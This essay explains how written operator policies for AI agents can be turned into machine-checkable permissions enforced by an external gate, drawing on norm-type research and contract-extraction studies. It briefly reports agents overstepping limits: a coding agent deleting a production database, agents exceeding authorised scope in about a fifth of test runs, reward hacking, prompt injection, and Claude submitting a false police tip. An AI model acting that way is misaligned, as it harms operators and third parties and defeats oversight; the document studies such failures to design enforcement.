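# Turning operator policies into machine-checkable permissions for AI agents

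## What an operator policy is and what a checkable permission is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by running other software through tool calls. A tool call is a request to run an outside function with stated arguments, for instance to refund $140 on order 1187. The operator is the business or organisation that deploys the agent and sets its rules, such as a shop with an agent on its customer-service line or an airline with one that rebooks passengers. An operator policy is the document that sets out what the agent may, must and must not do, and operators mostly write it in ordinary language.

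A checkable permission is much narrower than an operator policy. It is a rule that lets a program decide from recorded facts whether to allow a tool call. The program that applies such rules is a gate, which sits outside the agent and allows or refuses each tool call before the tool runs. Research has only partly answered whether software can turn an operator policy into a set of checkable permissions, and the answer depends heavily on the kind of sentence in the policy.

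The meaning of "policy" varies in the literature. *Policy Modeling and Reasoning in Sociotechnical Systems*, a 2025 research seminar report by De Vos, Fornara and colleagues, uses the word only for a representation that a machine can already process, and places it between social or legal norms and the mechanisms of a computer system. Here, an operator policy is the prose that comes before any such representation.

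Here is an invented operator policy for a shop whose agent handles refunds.

1. The agent may refund orders up to $200.
2. It must not refund orders older than 30 days unless the item was faulty.
3. It must get the customer's confirmation before changing an order.
4. It must answer complaints within a day.
5. It should be reasonable about late returns.
6. An agent that breaks the refund rules loses the refund tool.

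Suppose the shop gives the agent four tools, equally invented: `look_up_order(order_id)`, `issue_refund(order_id, amount)`, `change_order(order_id, changes)` and `send_message(customer_id, text)`.

### The policy as an instruction

The operator's easiest option is to paste the six sentences into the system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before a conversation. The model will often follow them, but nothing forces it to. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and opens with the case of a coding agent that deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing.

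Baracaldo gives several reasons why a policy in the prompt fails as enforcement. A language model's output is partly random, and a small problem such as a missing file can trigger unwanted actions. Models also follow system prompts imperfectly in ordinary use. Some do whatever gets a task marked as completed, which researchers call reward hacking. In prompt injection, an outsider plants text in an email or web page and the agent mistakes it for an instruction. She accepts such a policy as guidance, but objects when operators count it as enforcement even though a firmer mechanism is available.

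The tool may not catch the mistake either. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied airline-booking tools in *Reason Less, Verify More* that execute any well-formed call, including calls whose result the airline's policy forbids. If `issue_refund` works the same way, it checks that the order exists and pays out $900. No error appears, the agent reports that the job is done, and a manager reading the transcript finds nothing wrong. Rerunning the task doesn't solve this, because a deployed agent runs once and nothing in the transcript shows that the run went wrong. Some tools do check their own preconditions, such as a cancellation tool that rejects any order already shipped, and a gate on those tools mostly duplicates their checks.

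The problem is pressing in 2026 because agents with real tools still act outside their authorised scope. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and surrounding software on 286 tasks each, and the agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%). Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than under malicious injections (17.6%).

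The 19.2% figure is not a forecast for the shop. Zhang and colleagues based their tasks on 44 documented cases of overstepping, so the tasks involve situations where overstepping is likely. The scope in their tasks also came from a user's instruction, while the shop's would come from a written policy. They left the forbidden actions technically possible to see what agents do when only words restrain them. An operator who relies on the system prompt alone also leaves forbidden actions possible.

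### The gate

With a gate, the model no longer decides whether a tool call runs. Reddy and colleagues define their gate as a function that takes the tool's name, the arguments of the proposed call and the current state of the database, and returns either allow or reject. It writes nothing and uses no language model, so the same inputs always give the same verdict. When it rejects a call, the tool never runs, and the agent receives a reason in place of a result and can try something else. The agent may still fail the customer, because a gate prevents a known kind of wrong action but does not supply the right one.

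The design is an old one from access control. In the systems that Baracaldo describes, one component intercepts each request and a second looks up the relevant rules and decides, so an administrator can change the rules without changing the application. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applies this idea to agents, treating the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything and putting all enforcement outside it. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* documents a commercial version from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that intercepts the agent's requests at a gateway and checks each one against the operator's rules before the tool becomes available. AWS lists the risk that agents misinterpret business rules among its reasons for the product.

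### From sentence to permission

It takes five steps to get from "The agent may refund orders up to $200" to a verdict on a particular refund. People do them without noticing, which is one reason the work looks easier than it is.

A person or program first has to find the norm, which is a directed rule between two parties. Norms can be hard to find in real policy documents, which also contain greetings, definitions and background. Sentence 1 is easy to identify as a norm because it contains the word "may", a party and an act. The subject, the party the norm applies to, is the agent. The object, the party towards whom it applies, is presumably the shop, which gives the permission and owns the money, although the sentence leaves this out.

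The second step is to assign the norm a type. Sentence 1 is an authorisation; the other four types are commitments, prohibitions, powers and sanctions. An authorisation lets the subject act only if a condition holds. Read literally, sentence 1 permits small refunds and does not cover large ones. Every shopkeeper would take it to rule out a $900 refund, and classing it as an authorisation makes that limit explicit.

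The next step is to separate the condition from the action. The action, or consequent, is refunding an order. The condition, or antecedent, is "up to $200", which could limit either the value of the order or the amount of the refund. A $50 refund on a $900 order is allowed only if the limit applies to the refund. The order's value is the more natural grammatical reading, because "up to $200" follows "orders", but many shops would mean the refund amount.

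The fourth step binds the rule to tools and data. A binding attaches one rule to one tool, in this case `issue_refund`. If `change_order` can cancel an order and the payment system then automatically returns the money, the shop needs a second binding for that tool. The rule's condition also needs a predicate, a named condition that a program evaluates as true or false, and the predicate needs a source of data. On the first reading of the rule, the predicate compares 200 with the order total in the shop's database. The call's arguments contain only an order number and an amount, so a gate without access to the database could not evaluate the predicate.

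*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) defines a tool call as a tool paired with its arguments, and examines calls that break a rule because of facts that never appeared in the agent's context. Even a perfectly obedient agent would break such a rule, and only a check with access to the missing data can catch the violation.

The last step computes the verdict. On the order-value reading, the rule is

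```
allow issue_refund(order_id, amount) only if total(order_id) <= 200
```

Order 1187 has a recorded total of $140, so the condition is true and sentence 1 does not block the refund. If the total were $260, the condition would be false and the gate would block the refund. The call must also satisfy the other rules on the same tool, so if order 1187 is 45 days old and the item worked, sentence 2 blocks the refund.

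All of this works only when the agent makes a call that the gate can check. Sentence 4 covers a case where the agent should act, and if it does nothing and a complaint goes unanswered, there is no call for the gate to refuse.

### When no rule applies

A gate also needs a default for calls that no rule covers. It either refuses them (default deny) or allows them (default allow).

The choice between default allow and default deny changes the effect of sentence 1. Under default allow, a rule permitting refunds up to $200 has no effect, because a $5,000 refund is also allowed unless another rule forbids it. The word "only" has to become an explicit refusal. Under default deny, the limit needs no extra rule, but the invented policy leaves the agent unable to do its job. No sentence permits it to look up an order or send a message, and sentence 3 sets a condition on changing orders without permitting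 the changes. An operator who wants default deny must write down all the permissions that the policy left unstated because everyone assumed them.

Reddy and colleagues chose default allow. They also separately chose to make their gates fail-open, meaning that if a gate's own code crashes, the call goes ahead, so that bugs in the gate do not block legitimate work. For a tool that pays out money, a shop might reasonably want a crash to block the call instead.

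A case from the AI company Anthropic shows what can happen when a policy doesn't mention an action. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unwanted behaviour, one of which is its model Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police* that one submission was a false tip about an unsolved killing, sent to a Philadelphia police site. The instructions forbade creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and Anthropic describes the real-world impact of the cases it found as minimal. A default-deny gate with no rule permitting form submissions would have blocked the tip, provided the gate could tell a form submission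 from an ordinary page request.

### Well-formedness, fidelity, enforcement

People who say a policy "works" as code may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is poor evidence for the others.

One claim is that the rule is well formed, meaning that a gate can run it without absurd results. A rule on `issue_refund` that reads an argument called `fault_code` is malformed, because the tool takes no such argument. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), which describes a compiler from written policies to gates, reports a subtler defect. A language model turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no user could ever authenticate. Software can find many such faults by comparing the rule with the tool schemas, the machine-readable descriptions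 of what each tool accepts. When the AWS service drafts rules from plain English, it validates each draft against the tool schema and looks for conditions that can never be satisfied.

Fidelity is whether the formal rule means what its source clause means. A rule that caps refunds at $2,000 instead of $200 can pass every check on form and still be wrong. More often the difference is small. For example, under the other reading of sentence 1, the rule caps each refund at $200, so the agent can return $300 on a single order in two payments of $150, and each call passes. Whether that rule is faithful depends on what the shop meant, which we can't learn by inspecting the rule. A formal rule can be looser or stricter than its source. Yu and colleagues traced one unwanted calendar entry to a compiled condition weaker than its clause, while De Vos and colleagues mention a computational policy that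 omits a possibility the informal policy allowed.

Enforcement means that the gate actually stops the calls its rules forbid. A gateway checks only the traffic that passes through it, so an agent with a password to the payment system can bypass it by connecting directly. The gate's facts must also come from a source other than the agent's claims. For sentence 3, a gate that accepts the agent's statement that the customer confirmed enforces very little. Yu and colleagues therefore let their gate use only actual tool results and what the user wrote.

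De Vos and colleagues use slightly different categories. Their "validation" means checking whether a policy represents what its stakeholders need, which is close to fidelity but broader. "Verification" means checking whether agents' interactions, as designed, respect the policy, and "compliance" means checking the interactions as they happen. Both belong with enforcement. Their scheme has no separate category for well-formedness, perhaps because they start from policies that a machine can already process.

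The confusion is most harmful when someone reports a violation rate, because the rate counts breaches of the rule as someone encoded it. A gate could eliminate breaches of the $2,000 rule while the shop lost money on every transaction the gate allowed.

### Vague clauses and exceptions

The ambiguity in sentence 1 goes away once the operator picks a reading, but sentence 5 is vague. A clause is vague if it contains a term that leaves some cases unsettled, as "reasonable" does here. Refusing a parcel that came back one day late after a postal strike looks unreasonable, while refusing one that came back after two years does not. Two sensible managers would disagree about some cases in between, and no fact in the database would settle them.

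The shop could replace the sentence with "accept returns up to seven days late". That is checkable, but it is a new policy decision that belongs to the operator, not to a program translating the policy. The shop could also keep the word "reasonable" and have another language model judge each case. Baracaldo accepts such probabilistic enforcement for definitions that are fuzzy by nature, where nothing firmer exists, but advises against it for concrete ones. The two kinds are hard to separate in the example policy. If being reasonable about late returns includes refunding some of them after 30 days, sentence 5 loosens sentence 2, which is then no longer an exact rule.

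Sentence 2 also contains an exception, a condition under which a rule that would otherwise apply does not. This one is stated, and its form is easy:

```
refuse issue_refund(order_id, amount)
    if age_in_days(order_id) > 30 and not faulty(order_id)
```

`faulty` is harder to check than the order's age. The age can be calculated from the order date, but the only evidence of a fault may be the customer's complaint until somebody inspects the item. Until then the value should be "unknown", and the shop has to choose how the gate handles it. Treating unknown as false denies late refunds to customers whose items really are faulty, while treating it as true gives a late refund to anyone who claims a fault. The exception for faulty items also applies only to sentence 2. A faulty $500 item at 45 days is therefore still subject to the limit in sentence 1, which may surprise the person who wrote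 the policy.

A policy can also leave exceptions unstated. If the shop charged a customer twice for an order and the customer noticed after six weeks, the owner would want to return the second payment, but sentence 2 forbids it. Hospitals face this problem often enough to write the exception down in advance. Baracaldo describes "break-the-glass" rules, which let an emergency doctor open the chart of a patient who is not normally theirs. The shop has no such rule, so a gate that applies sentence 2 literally will block the refund.

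## Five types of norm: the ocean observatory's rule language

The five types of norm come from work on the Ocean Observatories Initiative (OOI), a thirty-year, $400 million programme through which laboratories, universities and schools share underwater vehicles, buoys, sensors and data. Munindar Singh's *Norms as a Basis for Governing Sociotechnical Systems* (2013) proposed a formal language for the rules of that sharing. The OOI would own few of the instruments, and no participant has authority over the others. Institutions in this position usually settle terms by phone, which works for a handful of instruments but not for the tens of thousands that the planners expected.

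Singh evaluates the language by showing that it can express the OOI's scenarios, such as one in which a teacher near Chesapeake Bay wants salinity readings from a researcher's sensors. In *The Uses of Norms*, Singh, Arrott and colleagues describe this project and several related ones as early-stage research. A person has to write every norm in the formal language by hand. The model therefore provides a form to translate policies into, but no method for translating them from prose.

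### One form for every norm

Every norm in the model has a subject, an object, a context, an antecedent and a consequent. The context is the organisation within which the norm arises, and it can hear complaints when someone breaks the norm. An organisation can be a member of a larger one, so a laboratory, like a researcher, can owe something to another laboratory.

A researcher who borrows an instrument and promises to return it within one hour of a request has made a commitment. The request is the antecedent and the return is the consequent. An owner who lets a colleague use the instrument between 7 and 9 this evening grants an authorisation, with the hours as its antecedent. An owner who forbids a borrower to change the instrument's firmware (its built-in software) imposes a prohibition. This prohibition has no condition, so its antecedent is "true".

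A power is the ability to change norms by an act that the organisation recognises, usually a declaration. For example, an owner adds her instrument to a sharing group by declaring that she is contributing it, after which other members can find it and ask to use it. A sanction specifies the consequence a party faces for violating another norm. The owner might give a poor rating to a borrower who tampered with the firmware, or the group might eject a reader who published the group's data elsewhere. The subject of a sanction is the party who suffers it, and the object is the party who imposes it.

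The form grew out of Singh's earlier work on promises between software agents. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) wrote a commitment as C(x, y, G, p), meaning that x owes it to y, within the group G, to make p true. He connected this to the tradition of the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, in which one particular party owes a duty to another. The later model adds a separate argument for the antecedent and extends the form to the other four types.

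### When a party violates a norm

Singh determines a norm's status when the norm ends, either because a party terminates it or because its time runs out. The status depends only on whether the antecedent and consequent are true at that point. A dash means the norm is neither satisfied nor violated.

| Antecedent | Consequent | Commitment | Authorisation | Prohibition | Sanction | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
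| false | false | – | – | – | – | – |
| false | true | satisfied | violated | – | – | – |
| true | false | violated | – | satisfied | – | violated |
| true | true | satisfied | satisfied | violated | satisfied | satisfied |

A colleague who uses the instrument at 10 pm violates the authorisation, because she acts while its antecedent is false. A borrower who changes the firmware violates the prohibition, because he acts while its antecedent is true. He violates the commitment by failing to return the instrument after the owner asks for it. If he returns it before anyone asks, he satisfies the commitment early.

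Singh counts a power as violated only when someone tries to use it and the attempt fails. The table lists no way to violate a sanction, so an owner who decides not to give the poor rating breaks no rule.

A gate enforces an authorisation by refusing the call until the antecedent becomes true, and a prohibition by refusing the call for as long as the antecedent is true. The gate has no single call to refuse for a commitment, because the commitment is violated when an hour passes without a return. Singh therefore puts commitments in a separate part of the agent's software, which chooses actions. When a commitment's antecedent holds, the agent's own decision rules fill in the details and the agent attempts the consequent.

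The table also shows that an authorisation with the antecedent "the order is at most $200" and a prohibition with the antecedent "the order is over $200" rule out exactly the same refunds. A gate still needs both types, because their effects differ when the operator adds a rule.

Suppose the shop adds "The agent may refund loyalty-card holders on orders up to $500." The original $200 authorisation doesn't cover a refund of a cardholder's $350 order, but the new one does. Singh disregards an apparent violation of one authorisation when the same act satisfies a more general one, so a gate that used his rule would allow the refund. If the shop had encoded its first limit as a prohibition on refunding orders over $200, that prohibition would still block the refund and the new permission would have no effect. Because adding authorisations widens what an agent may do and adding prohibitions narrows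 it, a translator that turns every "may" into a "must not" gives correct verdicts only until somebody edits the policy.

### Power and authorisation

Singh illustrates the difference with a system administrator who has the power to admit people to the OOI by creating accounts for them. The rules forbid her to create an account without approval from the membership department. If she does so anyway, the account still works and the new person is a member, though the OOI may later revoke the account and penalise her.

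Singh takes this idea from Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, who analysed power as one act counting as another within an institution. Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich, in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, give the example of a department in which a secretary's signature counts as the employer's. They also cite canon law, under which a man who leaves the priesthood keeps his sacramental powers but may not use them. Permission can also exist without power, since smoking may be permitted somewhere even if no one has conferred a power to smoke.

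Computer systems mostly don't distinguish permission to do something from the ability to do it. Sileno and colleagues point to the `GRANT` command in the MySQL database and the `Permit` result in XACML, a standard language for access rules. Both use a single setting for permission and ability.

Singh keeps them apart by writing two norms for one action. In simplified notation, his rules for taking an instrument back from a sharing group are:

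```
power:          if owner owns R and R is in the group
                then owner can withdraw R
authorisation:  if R is in the group and nobody is using R
                then owner may withdraw R
```

An owner who pulls her glider out in the middle of someone's experiment has the power to do so but not the authorisation. If an author writes a power without a matching authorisation, the system by default generates one with the antecedent "true", which removes this distinction by permitting the action at any time. An author who forgets the limit therefore gets the same result as in MySQL.

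The shop's agent has powers that the policy doesn't mention. If it uses `send_message` to tell a customer "we will refund you $900", the customer may reasonably treat the message as the shop's promise, and the agent has created a commitment without using the refund tool. Singh's software handles such indirect effects by working out everything an action would bring about under the rules and checking that each effect is authorised. A laboratory therefore cannot commit one researcher to rebooting another's instrument without the owner's consent. A program can make these checks in the OOI because messages there have fixed meanings, but the shop's agent writes free text, so a gate would first have to recognise that a sentence is a promise.

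### Blocking and sanctioning

Singh divides actions by whether they happen inside or outside the organisation's computer systems. He governs internal actions with authorisations, which need no sanctions because software can block any unauthorised action. A program checks every request to a shared instrument before the instrument acts on it. Software cannot block external actions, such as a borrower changing the firmware of an instrument on his bench or a reader posting data on a website that the OOI does not run. Singh governs these with prohibitions, and each needs a sanction because nothing else enforces it.

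A sanction has to refer to the norm it punishes, and the language allows this by letting the antecedent of one norm mention the state of another. Singh's rule against sharing a resource with outsiders looks like this in simplified form:

```
prohibition P:  if X is not a member and R is in the group
                then user may not share R with X
sanction:       if violated(P)
                then the group ejects user
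```

Norms may not refer to each other in a circle, so two norms cannot each depend on the violation of the other. Whoever imposes a sanction must have both the power and the authorisation to do so. An individual who lacks them can complain instead. If Ryzard, a researcher at the Monterey laboratory, misuses an instrument belonging to Bejan at the Chesapeake laboratory, Bejan complains to his own laboratory. The complaint passes through the organisation that links the two laboratories, and Monterey must discipline Ryzard or risk expulsion from that organisation.

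The administrator example doesn't fit this division well. Creating an account looks like an internal action, so the software should refuse it until the membership department approves. The example makes more sense if the approval exists only in an email or conversation, where no program can check for it.

Sanctions allow for judgement in a way that blocking does not. In one of Singh's scenarios, a researcher breaks a publication ban to warn the press about a severe algae bloom hidden beneath the surface of the bay. The OOI considers the case afterwards and absolves her because she was protecting public health. A gate would have blocked her message before anyone considered the circumstances, just as the shop's gate refuses a refund to the customer who was charged twice. But sanctions come after the harm, and a shop may never recover $900 that it has paid to the wrong person.

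An operator is in a better position than the OOI to block actions that break its rules. Singh and colleagues note that a guard that lets through only compliant actions can work when the party it controls is not autonomous. The shop's agent acts only through tools that the shop provides, so nearly everything it does is internal, and the shop can block breaches of prohibitions as well as of authorisations. Singh's design also includes a filter that checks an agent's attempted actions, by default against prohibitions too. However, each participant runs that filter as part of its own agent, and the others can't be sure that it is working, whereas the shop can put its gate outside the agent.

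### Computing norm states from records

A program that applies sanctions or monitors commitments has to know which norms someone has violated. In *Custard* (2016), Chopra and Singh built a compiler that turns norm definitions into queries in SQL, the standard database query language. In their example, a service stores patients' health records and lets a patient share them with a third party, such as a health coach, but prohibits the coach from forwarding them. One table records the date and time of each access by a third party, and another records the date and time of each forwarding. The query for violations looks for an access with a matching entry in the forwarding table.

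Commitments are harder to check because they are violated when something does not happen. The service commits to authorising a third party within a day of the patient's consent. If the authorisation is missing from the records five hours after the consent, the service has not yet violated its commitment. Chopra and Singh therefore treat an event as not having occurred only once the time for it has run out. They prove that later events cannot undo an established violation. The same method would handle the shop's duty to answer complaints. If a complaint arrives at 10:00 on Monday and nobody replies, a query at 15:00 that day returns nothing, and a query after 10:00 on Tuesday returns a violation.

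Custard has no separate type for sanctions. Instead, the service commits to declaring a third party "out of compliance" if it forwards data more than twice in a year, and the query counts the violations. The English version of this rule starts the year when the patient authorises the third party, but the formal version starts it when the patient signs up with the service. If a patient signs up in January and authorises a coach in November, the formal rule counts the coach's violations for only about two months. The published SQL for another norm has a similar error: it starts a waiting period zero days after a request, although the norm specifies one day. The compiler is useful because even simple norms produce queries tens of lines long, but it cannot detect when the person writing a norm has chosen the wrong starting date.

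Custard also treats authorisation differently. Chopra and Singh see the authorised party as having a claim on the authorising one, so if the service granted the coach access and then blocked it, the service would have to answer for that. They assume that access controls enforce every authorisation, so by convention no one can violate one and the query for violations always returns nothing. This convention is risky for an operator, because a refund that bypassed the gate would never appear as a violation. The 2013 reading, in which acting without the antecedent is a violation, suits an operator better, and Chopra and Singh say their method can also support it.

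### The refund policy, sorted

The six sentences of the invented policy sort as follows, with the agent as the subject throughout.

| Sentence | Type | Antecedent | Consequent | What a gate can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. May refund orders up to $200 | Authorisation | Order total is at most $200 | Refund the order | Refuse until the antecedent is true |
| 2. Must not refund orders older than 30 days unless faulty | Prohibition | Order is over 30 days old and the item is not faulty | Refund the order | Refuse while the antecedent is true |
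| 3. Must get confirmation before changing an order | Prohibition | Customer has not confirmed | Change the order | Refuse while the antecedent is true |
| 4. Must answer complaints within a day | Commitment | Customer complains | Reply within a day | No call to refuse; a monitor can report a missed deadline |
| 5. Should be reasonable about late returns | Unsettled | A return is late | Unclear | Nothing until the operator decides what it means |
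| 6. Loses the refund tool for breaking the refund rules | Sanction | Agent has violated sentence 1 or 2 | Shop removes the tool | Refuse every refund after a recorded violation |

Sentence 3 is the easiest to misclassify because its verbs alone do not determine its type. It contains "must" and requires an action, so it looks like a commitment. But an agent that never changes an order and never asks for confirmation has not broken the rule, which would be odd if it had a duty to ask. The sentence could also be an authorisation to change orders once the customer confirms. Both readings rule out the same calls, but an authorisation would also permit the changes, which the sentence does not clearly do.

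Sentence 5 could be a commitment to treat late returns fairly or an authorisation to accept some of them, and the shop may not have thought about which. No sentence confers a power, although sentence 6 implies that someone at the shop has the power to remove the tool.

The objects are mostly missing too. The agent might owe its reply to the customer or only to the shop, which determines who may complain when the reply is late. The shop could also use Singh's check that no party is prohibited from satisfying a commitment. If the shop later forbade the agent to message customers during a fraud investigation, and a complaint arrived at the start of a two-day investigation, the agent would have to break either the ban or its commitment to reply on time.

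### Sanctioning a software agent

In Singh's model, the parties to a norm are people and organisations, which he calls principals. A software agent represents its principal and has no autonomy from it. The shop's instructions to its agent would therefore be part of the shop's private decision-making rather than norms, and only the shop could owe anything to anyone. Treating the agent as the subject of a norm stretches the model. This is reasonable for checking tool calls, because agents built on language models do not reliably carry out their operators' instructions, but it makes sentence 6 hard to interpret.

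A poor rating deters a borrower who wants to borrow again. The shop's agent may keep no memory between conversations, in which case a penalty cannot affect its later behaviour unless someone puts the penalty into its instructions. It also has no money to compensate the shop. The remaining option is to take away its access, as *Governing Agents on the Web* (Charpenay, Baldoni and colleagues, 2023) proposes for software agents that negotiate organ donations for hospitals. An agent must not accept an organ after another hospital has offered a better match. If it does, the institution overseeing the exchange may reject its future requests. Of the four kinds of web component the paper compares, only a proxy, which forwards messages between the parties, guarantees that the institution can do this. Such a sanction is one more rule in a gate, with a past violation as its condition.

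The hospital bears the consequences, because it cannot accept an organ without an approved agent. The consequences of Sentence 6 would likewise fall on the shop and its customers. Sentence 6 also does not define "an agent". If the shop runs fifty copies of the same model with the same instructions, removing the tool only from the copy that made a bad refund leaves forty-nine others likely to make the same mistake. Removing it from all fifty also stops every valid refund.

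The sanction may also never apply. By Singh's table, a prohibition is satisfied as long as the act does not happen, so if the gate enforces sentences 1 and 2 perfectly, the agent can attempt a forbidden refund a hundred times without violating either. To sanction this, the shop would have to rewrite sentence 6 to count refused attempts, and then decide how many an honest agent might make while looking for a refund the rules allow.

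## Extracting norms from business contracts

Singh's rule language for the ocean observatory gave norms a fixed form, but a person still had to write each one. Business contracts provided the first direct test of whether software could find such norms in real text. They suit the test because a contract names its parties and states what each may expect of the other, often in hundreds of sentences.

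Gao and Singh (2014), in *Extracting Normative Relationships from Business Contracts*, built a program that takes a sentence from a contract, assigns it a type and picks out its parts. They wanted to give a system designer a draft to correct rather than a finished specification. They split commitments into two types, which brought the total number of types to six. A practical commitment is a promise to act, such as a manufacturer's promise to keep spare parts in supply. A dialectical commitment is a claim that something is true, such as a seller's warranty that she owns the goods.

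### How the 2014 program worked

The program discards every sentence that lacks a signal word, such as "can", "must", "warrant" or "agree". Gao and Singh checked this filter on one contract and found signal words in 63 of the 66 sentences that stated norms. One of the three sentences it would miss made the customer "responsible for" the cost of disposing of bad materials.

A parser then analyses the grammar of each remaining sentence, and the program turns the result into features, such as which modal verb appears, whether the sentence contains a negation and whether its subject is a company. To separate powers from authorisations, the program uses a list that groups verbs by their effects. "May terminate the contract" contains a social verb, because terminating changes a business relationship, which suggests a power. "May take possession of all ingredients" contains a physical verb, which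 suggests an authorisation. A statistical classifier learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each feature.

Four rules of thumb identify the parts of a norm. A sentence's grammatical subject and object usually contain the norm's subject and object. A clause beginning with "if" or "unless" is the antecedent, and the main clause is the consequent. If there is no such clause, the antecedent is "true", so the norm always applies.

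Gao and Singh drew 1,000 sentences from manufacturing contracts, removed 94 duplicates and 38 sentences of more than 80 words, and labelled the remaining 868 themselves. They trained the classifier on nine tenths of the sentences and tested it on the other tenth, repeating this with a different tenth each time until every sentence had been tested. Because reading those sentences had influenced their choice of features, they also labelled 99 new ones for a separate test. The F-measure combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) with recall (the share of true cases the classifier finds), and a perfect score is 1.

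| Type | Sentences, main test | F-measure | Sentences, new test | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical commitment | 223 | 0.83 | 46 | 0.90 |
| Dialectical commitment | 226 | 0.77 | 41 | 0.89 |
| Power | 146 | 0.76 | 1 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 146 | 0.68 | 7 | 0.55 |
| Prohibition | 85 | 0.66 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Sanction | 12 | 0.32 | 1 | 0 |
| Not a norm | 30 | 0.52 | 0 | – |
| Weighted mean | 868 | 0.74 | 99 | 0.84 |

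The classifier did best on commitments, the type a gate can use least. Of the five types with a reasonable number of examples, it scored lowest on authorisations and prohibitions, which are the types a gate enforces. It missed roughly 27 of the 85 prohibitions, and a default-allow gate built from its output would have let through everything those sentences forbade. The classifier found three of the twelve sanctions.

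Of the 99 new sentences, 87 were commitments, so the higher average of 0.84 may not reflect an improvement. The classifier found two of the three prohibitions and mislabeled six other sentences as prohibitions. Gao and Singh caution that the new test contains too few examples of norms other than commitments for reliable results.

### The conditions that the test left out

Gao and Singh report that only 50 of the 838 norms in the main sample have a condition, meaning an antecedent other than "true", but every sentence of the shop's refund policy has one. The program extracted 49 of the 50 correctly. That figure measures only precision, and the paper gives no count of the conditions the program missed.

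The program probably missed some conditions, because English has many ways to state one without "if" or "unless". One of the paper's example prohibitions forbids Danger Inc. from issuing a press release that mentions Sharp, the other party, "without Sharp's prior consent". Under the stated rule of thumb, this becomes an unconditional ban, and the words about consent stay inside the consequent. The program did catch some other forms. For example, it extracted "its request" as the antecedent of a right to audit "upon its request".

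Gao and Singh removed the long sentences because the parser could not handle them. These made up under 4% of their sample, but an 80-word limit can remove a much larger share of the sentences that deal with things going wrong. In *Mining Business Contracts for Service Exceptions*, Gao, Singh and Mehra (2012) searched the same contract repository for sentences with phrases such as "in the event of". A quarter of those sentences had 79 words or more in the manufacturing contracts, and 93 or more across all types of contract.

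The program also assumes that each sentence has one norm, which it takes from the main verb. In the contract used to check the filter, four of the 66 sentences with norms contained more than one. In one such sentence, the customer agrees that a bottling company may change its schedule on five days' notice but should not delay production by more than fifteen days. The main verb is "agrees", so the program would record a dialectical commitment and miss both the power to change the schedule and the limit on delays.

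Extraction accuracy also depends on the style of the document. Camilleri, Gruzitis and Schneider (2017), in *Extracting Formal Models from Normative Texts*, used a parser and hand-written rules to extract obligations, permissions and prohibitions from four documents, testing ten sentences from each. F-measures ranged from 0.86 for a university's PhD regulations down to 0.51 for GitHub's terms of service and 0.49 for Facebook's. Where GitHub "reserves the right" to modify a user's access, the tool recorded "reserve" as the action and "right" as its object. Terms of service are probably closer to an operator policy than a manufacturing contract is. Camilleri and colleagues excluded conditions and time limits from the scoring because those fields would always need editing by hand.

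### Asking a language model

Ten years after the first test, a language model could attempt the task without a parser or training examples. In *Extracting Norms from Contracts Via ChatGPT*, Haque and Singh (2024) gave GPT-3.5 definitions of commitments, prohibitions, authorisations and powers, followed by a clause. They left out sanctions and did not split commitments. The clauses came from CUAD, a collection of 510 contracts in which lawyers and law students had marked 41 kinds of clause. They concentrated on clauses about termination and change of control, which had been hard for earlier software to identify. They chose 100 clauses at random and another 50 for their difficult logic, which they found by searching for words such as "and", "or", "upon" and "unless".

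They judged the results by reading them and considered many of the extractions good, but they published no accuracy rate, so nobody can compare the model's performance with the 2014 scores. Early prompts did not say which party was the subject for each type, and the model often named the right parties in the wrong roles. Stating this in the prompt reduced these mistakes.

The remaining errors fall into several classes. The model often confused what a party may do with what it must do. Given a clause that lets either party terminate an agreement by written notice after a change of control, it produced both an authorisation and a commitment to terminate. An agent that acted on the commitment would end the agreement whenever either company changed hands. Haque and Singh count the authorisation as correct, although it omits the written notice.

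In other cases the model dropped details. One clause kept an agreement in force until 18 March 2021 unless either party ended it sooner with 30 days' written notice. The model returned three norms, all about termination, and none included the date or the 30-day notice period.

The model also divided conditions in the wrong place. One contract allowed MusclePharm to assign the agreement to an acquirer without consent if the acquirer had comparable financial resources and took on MusclePharm's obligations in writing. The model made the first condition the antecedent and the second the consequent, so its output omitted the permitted act, assigning the agreement.

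The model sometimes invented content. For example, it expanded the abbreviation "VS" to "Vendor Services" when it stood for VirtualScopics. It also left parts of a norm empty, most often the subject or object. An empty part can be correct, since some norms have no condition.

Software can detect an empty subject, and an operator can have a person fill it in. The missing 30 days is worse because the output looks complete. A rule that accepts any written notice is well formed, so the error can be found only by comparing the rule with the clause.

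### A right to terminate

Haque and Singh open their results with an extraction they present as fully correct. A company called Rogers may terminate its agreement at any time on 60 days' written notice, and the model labels this an authorisation. By the paper's definitions it is a power, because terminating ends Rogers's commitments under the agreement, and they note that termination is usually a power. They also treat the authorisation label as correct in at least one other termination example.

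The slip is easy to make because both types use the word "may", but it changes how a gate should work. Suppose the shop's agent can end a supplier's contract, and the operator records this as an authorisation attached to a `cancel_contract` tool. The gate then checks the notice period only when the agent calls that tool. It does not check a message saying "we are giving you notice", which may also end the contract, just as a message can promise a refund. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) describes eFLINT, a language that keeps the two types separate, as Singh's does.

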